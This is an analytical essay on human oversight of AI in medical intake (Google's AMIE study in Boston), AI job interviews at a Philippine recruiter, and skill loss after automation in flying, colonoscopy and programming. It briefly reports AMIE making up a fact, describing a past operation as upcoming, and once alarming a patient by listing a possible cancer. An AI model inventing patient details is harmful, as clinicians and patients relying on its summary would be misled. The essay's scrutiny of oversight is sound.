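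AMIE, now running on Gemini 2.5, interviewed each patient by text up to five days before the appointment. It chose its questions based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. It then summarised the information it had collected and invited corrections. Unlike guardrailed AMIE, this version also told patients which conditions might explain their symptoms, for discussion at the appointment. The clinician received a summary and the transcript, which included those possible conditions. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, but the researchers kept it from both the patient and the clinician.

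A doctor specialising in internal medicine watched every chat live through screen sharing, out of the patient's sight. These supervisors had instructions to interrupt if any of four things happened:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction with the AI caused the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
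- The patient asked to stop.

When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same video call, addressed any concerns and corrected any errors AMIE had made. The patient's later appointment was always with a different clinician.

Of the 114 patients who started the chat, 100 finished it and 98 went on to their appointment. Of the other two, one had recovered by then, and one was outside Massachusetts and state law did not allow her telehealth visit. The analysis covers the 98 who had their appointment.

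### Three remarks by supervisors, or six

No supervisor had to stop a chat, which is reassuring about what AMIE said. But the four stopping rules are poorly suited to catching what it failed to ask. Supervisors could also leave minor errors they noticed for the conversation afterwards, and 100 chats are too few to rule out a rare but serious failure.

The preprint lists three occasions when a supervisor spoke to the patient. One supervisor corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. That supervisor could settle the doubt immediately by asking the patient, unlike a doctor who reads the transcript later.

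*The Lancet* has since published a peer-reviewed version, which Schaekermann announced for Google on 8 October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). News coverage of that version gives a higher count. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" chats. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* breaks these down into one conversation in which AMIE made something up and five to which clinical information was added.

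Six is therefore the maximum number of chats in which a supervisor had something to correct or add. If the invented statement and one of the five additions came from the same chat, the total is five. The invented statement is probably the misdated operation, and the preprint's other two remarks would fit among the five additions, which leaves three additions that the preprint doesn't list. The published version may also count smaller pieces of information that supervisors supplied after the chat, though this is a guess. Both versions report no stops, and by the published count, supervisors corrected or added something in about one chat in 20.

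### The accuracy of AMIE's diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record, including later test results and specialists' notes, and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). The match was among the first three conditions in 73 cases (75%) and came first in 55 (56%).

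This is a stronger reference standard than SymptomAI's, which relied on participants to report their own diagnoses, but AMIE could still have influenced it. The three doctors had not seen AMIE's list, but the clinicians who wrote in the records had received it before the appointment. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis. If a clinician adopted one of AMIE's suggestions and the symptoms then went away, the chart review would probably have counted AMIE as correct. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but this could equally be because complaints that need no test are easier to diagnose. Accuracy was still high in the tested group.

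A panel of eight doctors, three per case, also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in how appropriate (p = 0.1) or safe (p = 1.0) the plans were. They rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

AMIE wrote its plan before anyone had examined the patient, while many of the clinicians had read AMIE's interview. The ratings therefore compare AMIE alone with clinicians who often had its help, and they don't measure how well those clinicians would have done without it. The clinicians' advantage on practicality makes sense, because someone who works at the clinic knows which tests it can do that day and may know what the patient is willing to try.

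### From gathering facts to verifying them

The researchers interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most participants. The clinicians said AMIE had changed the appointment from gathering data to verifying it. Patients arrived with their thoughts in order, and the clinicians could spend more of the visit on advice and treatment. They compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and often found them more detailed than the clinic's usual intake notes.

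The comparison with a student suggests checking AMIE's history as a supervising doctor normally checks a student's, by going back to the patient and repeating the important questions. Clinicians who did this would keep much of their control over the framing. If they only confirmed what the summary contained, AMIE's history would have determined what the appointment was about. The interviews don't establish which was more common.

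After the appointments, clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those surveys, the clinician had not had a chance to read either the transcript or the summary, and so could not check AMIE's work. The surveys therefore confirm that the clinician read AMIE's work for only 44 visits, or 45%. If every clinician who skipped the survey had read AMIE's work, the share would be 84%. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, the researchers sent the transcript to the trainee and not to the senior doctor overseeing the plan.

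If a clinician didn't read the transcript, the harm was limited because the patient still had an ordinary appointment, in which the clinician asked their own questions and had no AI diagnosis to influence them. Under asynchronous oversight, the doctor has only the transcript, so a doctor who approved a case without reading the transcript would provide no check.

The 44 surveys from clinicians who had read AMIE's work were mostly positive. Clinicians found the work helpful for preparing in 75% of the surveys and trusted the information in 64%. In 57% (25 visits), they thought the chat had definitely (21%) or probably (36%) changed what they did. In 18% they thought it had not, and in the rest they could not decide or did not answer.

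The 57% figure shows that AMIE's interview influenced care, but not whether the influence was good. A clinician who ordered a useful test because of the transcript would answer yes, and so would one who dropped a question because AMIE seemed to have covered it. Clinicians may also fail to notice when AMIE's suggestions have anchored them.

Five of the seven doctors who supervised the chats gave interviews. They described AMIE as thorough and broadly in agreement with their own reading of the cases, but warned against patients or clinicians relying on it too much and against anchoring on its diagnosis. Their warning was a judgement about future use, and the study did not measure anchoring.

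AMIE's confidence would be a poor guide to which cases need a closer look. The researchers used a language model to track AMIE's possible diagnoses after each turn of the conversation. AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether or not its final list was right.

### What a second interview can catch

A transcript contains only the answers to the questions AMIE asked. If AMIE asks the sleepless patient only about regular medicines and the patient truthfully answers "none", a doctor could read the whole transcript without learning about the steroid.

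The panel found AMIE's interviews inadequate on medication history in only one of the 98 cases, on past medical history in two and on family history in four. Those are good results, but they have the same limit, because the raters could not know what a patient had forgotten or misunderstood.

A clinician seeing the patient can word the question differently. Asking "What have you taken in the past two weeks, even for a few days?" would probably uncover the steroid, while "You don't take any regular medicines, is that right?" would get the same truthful answer as before. AMIE had already asked each patient to confirm its summary, so reading it back for another confirmation adds little. A second interview is a much better check when the clinician gathers some of the facts again.

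The clinician can also learn what has changed since the chat. The Boston appointments took place up to five days later, long enough for a symptom to worsen or disappear, or for a patient to start a new medicine. If the patient comes in person, the clinician can examine them, notice hesitation over an answer, and compare their account with the one they gave AMIE. A difference between the two accounts shows the clinician where to ask another question, even before anyone knows which account is right.

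Two patients raised concerns during their chats with AMIE that differed from the reasons for their visits in the clinic's records. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The researchers withdrew both patients because the study excluded those topics.

The mistaken framing in these two cases came from the clinic's ordinary booking process, and the AI interview exposed it. This counts in favour of AI intake, at least when the alternative is a short note made at booking. The cases also illustrate why it helps to ask more than once, since people may not want to tell a receptionist about a private worry, and some may prefer to tell a doctor rather than a chatbot, or the reverse. The study offers no evidence on how well AMIE or the clinicians would have handled the real problem, because both patients left it.

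By the time patients in Boston saw a clinician, they had already rehearsed their story with AMIE, read its summary and seen its list of possible diagnoses, so the second interview was not fully independent of the first. Clinicians welcomed this preparation, and contrasted these patients with others who arrive with scattered information from the internet. But a well-organised story may follow AMIE's framing of the problem. If AMIE had attributed a patient's insomnia to stress, the patient might open the appointment by describing a stressful month at work. A clinician could then mistake the agreement between the patient and the transcript for independent confirmation.

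As a simple precaution, the clinician could ask an open question and listen to the answer before reading AMIE's summary. This would lose some of the summary's benefit, since clinicians valued being prepared. Alternatively, they could read the patient's account beforehand and leave the list of diagnoses until later. Brodeur and colleagues did not test either arrangement or count how often an appointment turned up an important fact that the chat had missed. Recording those facts would be the most direct way to measure the second interview's value.

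### What a study without a comparison group cannot show

Every patient in the study chatted with AMIE, so there is no comparison group of similar patients who had ordinary appointments. The study therefore can't show whether AMIE made diagnoses more accurate, shortened appointments or prepared clinicians better than a nurse's questions or a paper form would have. It also can't show whether anchoring on AMIE's list led clinicians to miss diagnoses they would otherwise have made.

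The study also cannot separate AMIE's effect from the supervisor's. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat (p < 0.001), but they filled in that survey after a doctor had answered their concerns and corrected any errors, so some of the improvement may be due to the doctor. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of General Practitioners, told Hits Radio that because a doctor closely supervised every conversation and then spoke to the patient, the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without that oversight. The researchers agree that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

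Telling patients about possible diagnoses may also do harm that a study of this size can barely detect. According to Hits Radio, a doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. A clinician might also have had to mention cancer to that patient, but could have chosen when to do so and explained how likely it was. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether patients who used AMIE worried more overall than they would have while waiting for an ordinary appointment.

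The participants were also easier to interview than the clinic's usual patients. People over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits during the study, but about half of the participants were under 50. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer chats because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines and complicated histories. A missed medicine is also most likely to matter for these patients.

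A lack of comparison is normal for a first feasibility study, which tests whether a clinic can run a system at all without obvious danger to patients. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a larger trial that did have a comparison group, with 2,069 participants analysed from two centres in China. Some of them used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, who received its report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Patients and their companions also rated ease of communication higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

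Because the trial had a comparison group, it can show that PreA shortened already brief consultations by more than a quarter. The Boston study could not have shown such an effect for AMIE. But the specialists in the comparison group received a report with only the patient's age and sex, so the trial doesn't show that PreA is better than a good questionnaire. Patients lost nothing if specialists dropped only questions that PreA had already asked well. However, they may have dropped questions that would have exposed PreA's mistakes, which would have weakened their check on PreA, and neither the length of a consultation nor a communication rating would reveal this.

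### The nationwide trial with Included Health

On 3 February 2026, Google announced a randomised trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). Once an ethics board approved it, the trial would recruit consenting patients across the country and compare the AI with standard clinical practice. By early December 2026, Google did not appear to have announced that approval, a start date or any results.

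A control group would fill the largest gap left by the Boston study. How much the trial can show about oversight will depend on details missing from the announcement, including whether a clinician will interview each patient again after the AI does. The trial will take place in virtual care, where clinicians can't do a full physical examination and rely even more on what patients tell them. If the clinicians work mainly from the AI's account, they will be in much the same position as the reviewers in the simulated clinic. If they question the patients themselves, the trial could record which facts emerged only in that second conversation and whether those facts changed the treatment.

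## AI job interviews with human hiring decisions

Unlike the Boston study, a much larger hiring experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2025), *Voice AI in Firms*, had a comparison group. It covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, received between March and June 2025. Their partner, PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff for large American and European companies, randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to an AI voice agent (40,103), a human recruiter (13,557) or a choice between the two (13,396). In all three groups, a human recruiter decided whom to hire.

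### The employer's guide, the AI's follow-ups and the recruiter's verdict

The employer did most of the framing before any interview began. It wanted people who spoke good English, had relevant experience, would accept the pay and would stay in the job. Its interview guide covered up to 14 topics, including the applicant's commute, education, salary expectations and reasons for leaving earlier jobs. Recruiters had to follow the guide but could tailor their questions, for example by asking about an employment gap.

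The AI used the same guide in the same order. The guide worked much like the approved question lists in SymptomAI's standard interviews. A language model fine-tuned on thousands of interviews chose each follow-up question within that structure, and guardrails blocked anything off topic. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the final decision.

Applicants who completed the interview took a 30-minute test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviewed the transcript, the recording and the test results, scored the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether to make an offer.

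The two main groups differed in more than who asked the questions. Recruiters who conducted an interview also judged it, but those who judged an AI interview had not taken part in it. About a quarter of applicants applied in person at a recruitment centre, where recruiters interviewed people face to face while the AI spoke to them by phone.

### More offers and more people starting work

| Share of all applicants assigned to each interviewer | Human recruiter | AI | Relative increase |
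|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI group had about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed a month later. All three differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). In a survey after the experiment, 61% of the firm's recruiters expected the AI's interviews to be worse than human ones, and only 15% expected them to lead to more offers.

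About 82% of those who started work were still there a month later, whether an AI or a human had interviewed them. The AI group had more employees after a month because more of its applicants had started. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people who accepted an offer and started the job were 6% more likely to stay if the AI had interviewed them. But in the paper, that 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

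The latest version of the paper, revised in September (Jabarian and Henkel 2026), again reports a 12% rise in offers and says that job starts and retention also rose. It also reports that the people hired were no less productive, which addresses the concern that the firm had gained more employees at the expense of quality. In a November 2026 video for Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, Jabarian said that the retention advantage lasted up to four months. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study ended, according to the 2025 paper, which also says that the firm had no role in the analysis.

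### What happened in the interviews

The AI covered more of the interview guide than human recruiters did, averaging 6.8 topics compared with their 5.5. It reached ten or more topics in 50% of interviews, while recruiters did so in 25%. These figures come from a language model's reading of the transcripts.

Human recruiters covered fewer topics partly because they ended about 25% of their interviews early, after finding that the applicant did not meet a requirement such as living close enough to the office. The AI did this in about 7% of its interviews. A recruiter who learns that someone cannot get to work has little reason to ask about salary, so covering few topics does not always mean the interview was poor.

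Ending an interview early is also a hiring decision, and recruiters in the human group made it during the conversation. In the AI group, more of these decisions came later, at the review. Some applicants whom a recruiter would have cut off may therefore have finished the interview, taken the test and received an offer. Jabarian and Henkel did not test how much this contributed to the rise in offers.

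The AI crashed or stalled in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue talking to an AI.

Applicants also talked differently to the AI. They had more exchanges with it and used a richer vocabulary, both of which were associated with more job offers when humans did the interviewing. They also said "okay" and "yeah" less often and asked fewer questions. Applicants who did these things more tended to get fewer offers. Jabarian and Henkel conclude that the AI drew out more of the information recruiters needed. That is plausible, but these patterns show what recruiters tended to reward, which may differ from what makes someone good at the job. It is also doubtful that fewer questions from applicants is an improvement. The firm's scoring guide associates its top mark with asking relevant questions, and an applicant who doesn't ask about working hours may not learn in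 time that the job runs from 8 p.m. to 5 a.m.

The 2026 version attributes the AI's advantage to "controlled variance", meaning that its interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' but still responded to each applicant. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that a recruiter may perform well in the morning and become less consistent as they tire. If this is right, the AI helped mainly by applying the employer's framing more reliably.

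### Judging an interview someone else conducted

Recruiters gave the AI's interviews better scores than their own. Among people who applied in person, 15% of AI interviews received the lowest score, compared with 28% of human ones. The share with the top score was nearly the same for both, so the main difference was that the AI had fewer poor interviews and more average ones.

But recruiters relied less on the interview score when the AI had asked the questions. Jabarian and Henkel estimated how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each score (a fairly typical difference between applicants) raised the chance of an offer, holding the other scores constant.

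| Increase in the chance of an offer | Recruiter's own interview | AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interview score | 10.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Higher English test score | 11.5 points | 13.7 points |

The drop in reliance on the interview was larger among recruiters who had said interviews mattered more to them than tests. It also appeared in a wider sample that included phone applicants. The greater reliance on the English test was less certain and was not statistically significant in the wider sample.

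This looks like sensible caution. The test gave recruiters evidence collected without the AI, which the doctors reviewing AMIE's cases did not have. However, the estimates in the table come only from people who applied in person. Recruiters may have trusted their own interviews more because they had met those applicants, whatever they thought of the AI.

Recruiters also kept their own standards. Those who made more offers after their own interviews also tended to make more after the AI's (a correlation of 0.87), although some of the variation between recruiters probably reflects differences in local applicants and jobs. The AI made the questions more uniform, but an applicant's chances could still depend on which recruiter reviewed the application.

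Human review became a bottleneck. Among phone applicants who were eventually hired, the median time from first interview contact to offer was 6.7 days with the AI, compared with 2.6 days with a recruiter. This more than cancelled out the time saved in scheduling, and the whole process took a median of 22 days instead of 19. Firms might be tempted to recover those days by having recruiters skim the transcripts, but the experiment does not show whether the gains would persist if they did.

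### Better information or better oversight

Better hiring results do not show that the recruiters' oversight worked, because every group had it. To measure what the recruiters added, the firm would also have needed a group in which a fixed rule determined who got offers. About nine in ten applicants received no offer, so recruiters could say no, but many of those applicants never completed the interview or test. The study also does not measure how often a recruiter caught a mistake by the AI.

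There is some evidence that recruiters received better information. Of the applicants offered a job, 68% started in the AI group and 65% in the human group. They first had to pass the client company's checks and training, so this share partly reflects how well recruiters chose. If recruiters had only become more generous, the extra offers would probably have gone to weaker applicants, and the share should have fallen.

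The evidence is not strong. Among people who accepted an offer, the gap in the share who started the job was 3.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences between applicants. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for similar outcomes among applicants with the same recruiter. The longer wait for an offer may also have contributed to the gap, if people in a hurry took other jobs and those who remained were keener to start.

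Separating the interviewer from the judge may also have helped. A recruiter who has just had an awkward conversation may judge the applicant more harshly than a colleague who reads the transcript would. The experiment has no group in which recruiters judged interviews conducted by other recruiters, so it cannot separate this effect from the effect of using an AI interviewer.

No independent replication of the experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest study is *Better Together* (Aka and Palikot, 2025), which reports two field experiments on a recruitment platform. One kept the pool of candidates the same and randomly varied whether recruiters saw a report of each candidate's AI interview. The other made the AI interview a required step in a live hiring process. In the two experiments, candidates shortlisted with the AI's information were 17.5 and 20 percentage points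 more likely to pass a final interview with a human who did not know how they had been shortlisted.

The first of these experiments isolates the effect of information better than the PSG study because it changed only the recruiters' information. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points, and the larger one is compatible with no effect. The comparison was with résumés alone, so the results support giving recruiters an interview to read but don't show that an AI conducts it better than a person.

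Based on the two papers, better information is the most likely explanation for the improvement. The recruiters may well have been essential to it, but neither paper measures whether they were.

### What applicants chose and said

When PSG offered applicants a choice, 78% chose the AI, but the offer favoured it. Applicants read on the web page that they could schedule an AI interview at their convenience but would have to fit a human interview around the recruiter's availability. If they did not respond in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Many applicants may have chosen the AI to get an earlier appointment. Those who chose the AI also had somewhat lower test scores, particularly in English.

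Applicants rated the firm almost the same whether an AI or a human interviewed them. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but no less fair or comfortable. Only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

Other job seekers seem less willing. In *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, Cawley (2026) reports resistance among people who already have a job and can be selective. In their live experiment, Aka and Palikot found that 75% of the candidates invited to an AI interview did not complete it, and that completion had more to do with candidates' motivation to find a job than with their likely performance. Applicants still have to spend time on an AI interview even though it costs the employer little.

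### Fairness to the people who were not hired

Retention can be measured only for applicants who were hired, so the results don't show whether recruiters rejected people who would have done the job well.

Retention can rise because recruiters reject applicants unfairly. The most common reasons for resigning from these jobs included returning to education and looking after children. The guide has the interviewer ask about study plans, and recruiters assess how likely each applicant is to leave early. An AI that was better at getting people to mention their children could raise retention by helping recruiters reject more parents. There is no evidence that this happened, but the retention figures would look equally good either way. The 2025 paper does not report offer rates by gender, age or disability, although the firm recorded gender.

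About 3% of applicants interviewed by AI felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human (p = 0.02). Jabarian cites this in Chicago Booth Review as a sign that the AI avoided some of the bias found in other studies. The result is encouraging, but the 6% represents only 22 people. Applicants also could not see how the recruiter judged the interview record afterwards.

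People's sense of fairness can be a poor guide to how fairly an employer treats them. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) describes a simulated interview for a customer-support job, in which the researchers varied whether the AI interviewer's avatar matched the participant's race and sex. *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews* (Nordqvist, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment and reports that the 220 participants' trust fell if they did not get the job. Those who most resembled the avatar were more likely to feel unfairly treated, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A review of AI recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an AI's rejection when a human manager also reviewed it. An employer could gain that goodwill even if the manager never changed a decision.

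There is even less evidence on accents and disability. PSG's system used speech recognition designed for Filipino-accented English, but the paper gives no error rates for different accents. A recruiter who listens to the recording can correct a transcription error but can't recover the follow-up question the AI would have asked if it had transcribed the answer correctly. An applicant who stammers could face a similar problem if the AI treats a pause as the end of an answer, and the paper does not report results for such applicants.

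Consistent questions also do not guarantee honest answers. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) reports on research which found that AI interviews change how candidates behave and cannot detect when they exaggerate. Applicants who describe their experience modestly could lose out to those who inflate it, and a recruiter reading both transcripts may be unable to tell them apart. An employer could learn more about the people it turns away by hiring a few at random from just below its usual standard and seeing how they perform.

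## What happens to skill after automation: colonoscopy, flying and programming

The doctors who reviewed AMIE's cases and the recruiters at PSG knew how to interview people themselves, so they could compare an AI's interview with what they would have asked. That ability may fade if an AI does the asking for years. Deskilling is the loss of a professional's skill after a machine takes over its use. Newcomers have a different problem, because they may never learn to ask.

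Researchers have measured these effects in flying, colonoscopy and programming, where mistakes are easier to count than in an interview.

### Why supervisors need the practice that automation removes

The problem is much older than chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched, ready to take over if something went wrong.

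An operator who only watches gets no practice at controlling the plant. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one by the time the computer fails. Knowledge needed to diagnose faults fades too, because people recall best what they use often. And operators usually have to take over when the plant is already behaving oddly, which takes more skill than routine operation.

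Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching was enough, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. AI intake is at a similar stage now, because the doctors who check its cases learned to take histories themselves.

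Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it was doing. A doctor gets a similar feel for a patient while interviewing them, but has to reconstruct it when reading an interview that an AI conducted. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that their employer had installed because it did the job better than they did. They can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The doctors who edited AMIE's diagnoses without improving them were in much the same position.

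Her paper is a short theoretical argument that draws on other people's studies. It doesn't estimate how quickly skills fade or how much the loss varies by skill.

### Pilots who could still fly but lost track of the flight

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested different flying skills separately. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a NASA simulator with and without various parts of the automation.

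The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells pilots which control movements to make. On arrival, the group missed 8% of its speed targets with the autopilot on, 23% when steering by hand with the flight director, and 15% when steering by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a modest loss of skill.

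The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. A computer normally follows the route and sets up each new leg. Casner and colleagues took the computer away and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon, which all of them had learned but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so nearly all still knew how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the recorded errors.

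The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that normally warns of them.

| What the pilots did | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Strayed off course or altitude, or neared a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |

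Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't investigate. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because it affected every airspeed reading in the cockpit. Half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times before they resolved the fault.

These results fit a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues set out to extend. In that study, pilots who had not flown for four months kept their well-learned hand-eye skills but got much worse at recalling procedures, tracking their position and recognising abnormal situations.

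The 2014 study can't show that automation caused the pilots' difficulties, because it didn't test them earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots of less automated aircraft. The pilots also practiced some skills more than others. Eleven of the 16 sometimes flew with the autopilot off, which may help explain why their hand-flying lasted better than their radio navigation.

Attention may matter as well as practice. Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often also made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. That is plausible, but pilots who concentrate well might also navigate better during the test itself, whatever their habits at work.

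### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

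Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

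The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small or very large.

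Differences between the patients are harder to rule out. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62). After the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. But adjusting for only two age bands can miss differences within each band, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) also thinks some differences between the groups probably remained.

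Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed appointments for people on the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies at the four centres rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas.

Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before the software arrived. In a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. If the patients had been similar in both periods, the AI-assisted rate should probably have been higher than the original one. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, and that this may have inflated AI's apparent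 benefit in earlier trials.

The time windows were short, one mainly in autumn and the other in winter. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. For the same reason, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. If AI did cause the fall, they were probably searching less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI may leave doctors less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on. Data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel would have helped test this, but the study had none.

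The results also varied widely within the overall figure. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, a change small enough to be chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, which could have happened because those rates were unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, and the doctors found six cancers before AI and eight afterwards. The study is weak evidence of how much deskilling AI caused, though it is a good reason to investigate further.

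### Studies that found no lasting decline

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors at one hospital for three years, from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. The researchers compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without, using propensity score matching, which pairs patients who, judging by their recorded characteristics, were equally likely to be examined with AI. They then kept a running tally of each group's results, so that a lasting change in performance would show up as a change in the curve.

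Detection without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors whose original detection rate was at least 25% and did not change significantly among the rest. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI and that the study included no beginners. The editorial is wrong to report that the decline in the Polish study was largest among less experienced doctors, since all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

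*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more adenomas of 6 mm or larger without AI, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, the patients examined without AI may have had more disease, despite the matching. In that case, the steady detection rate in those rooms would be weaker evidence that the doctors had kept their skills.

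*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian trial, comes closer to testing for lasting effects. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

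| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. But among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, close to the size of the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors did their last set of colonoscopies about 17 months after their first, on average, and might have improved more in that time without AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

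Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the Polish study to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. This explanation is reasonable, but the Japanese doctors also had AI in only some rooms, and their results did not decline. A clinic that adopts AI intake would probably keep using it, so even a temporary loss would matter.

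### People who are still learning

A trainee has no old skill to lose, so researchers need to measure what the trainee learns. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of how people use AI cover huge numbers of users but don't show whether anyone is learning, while controlled studies measure learning on a much smaller scale. The paper concludes that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

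*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes one such controlled study of 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. Half of the programmers could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

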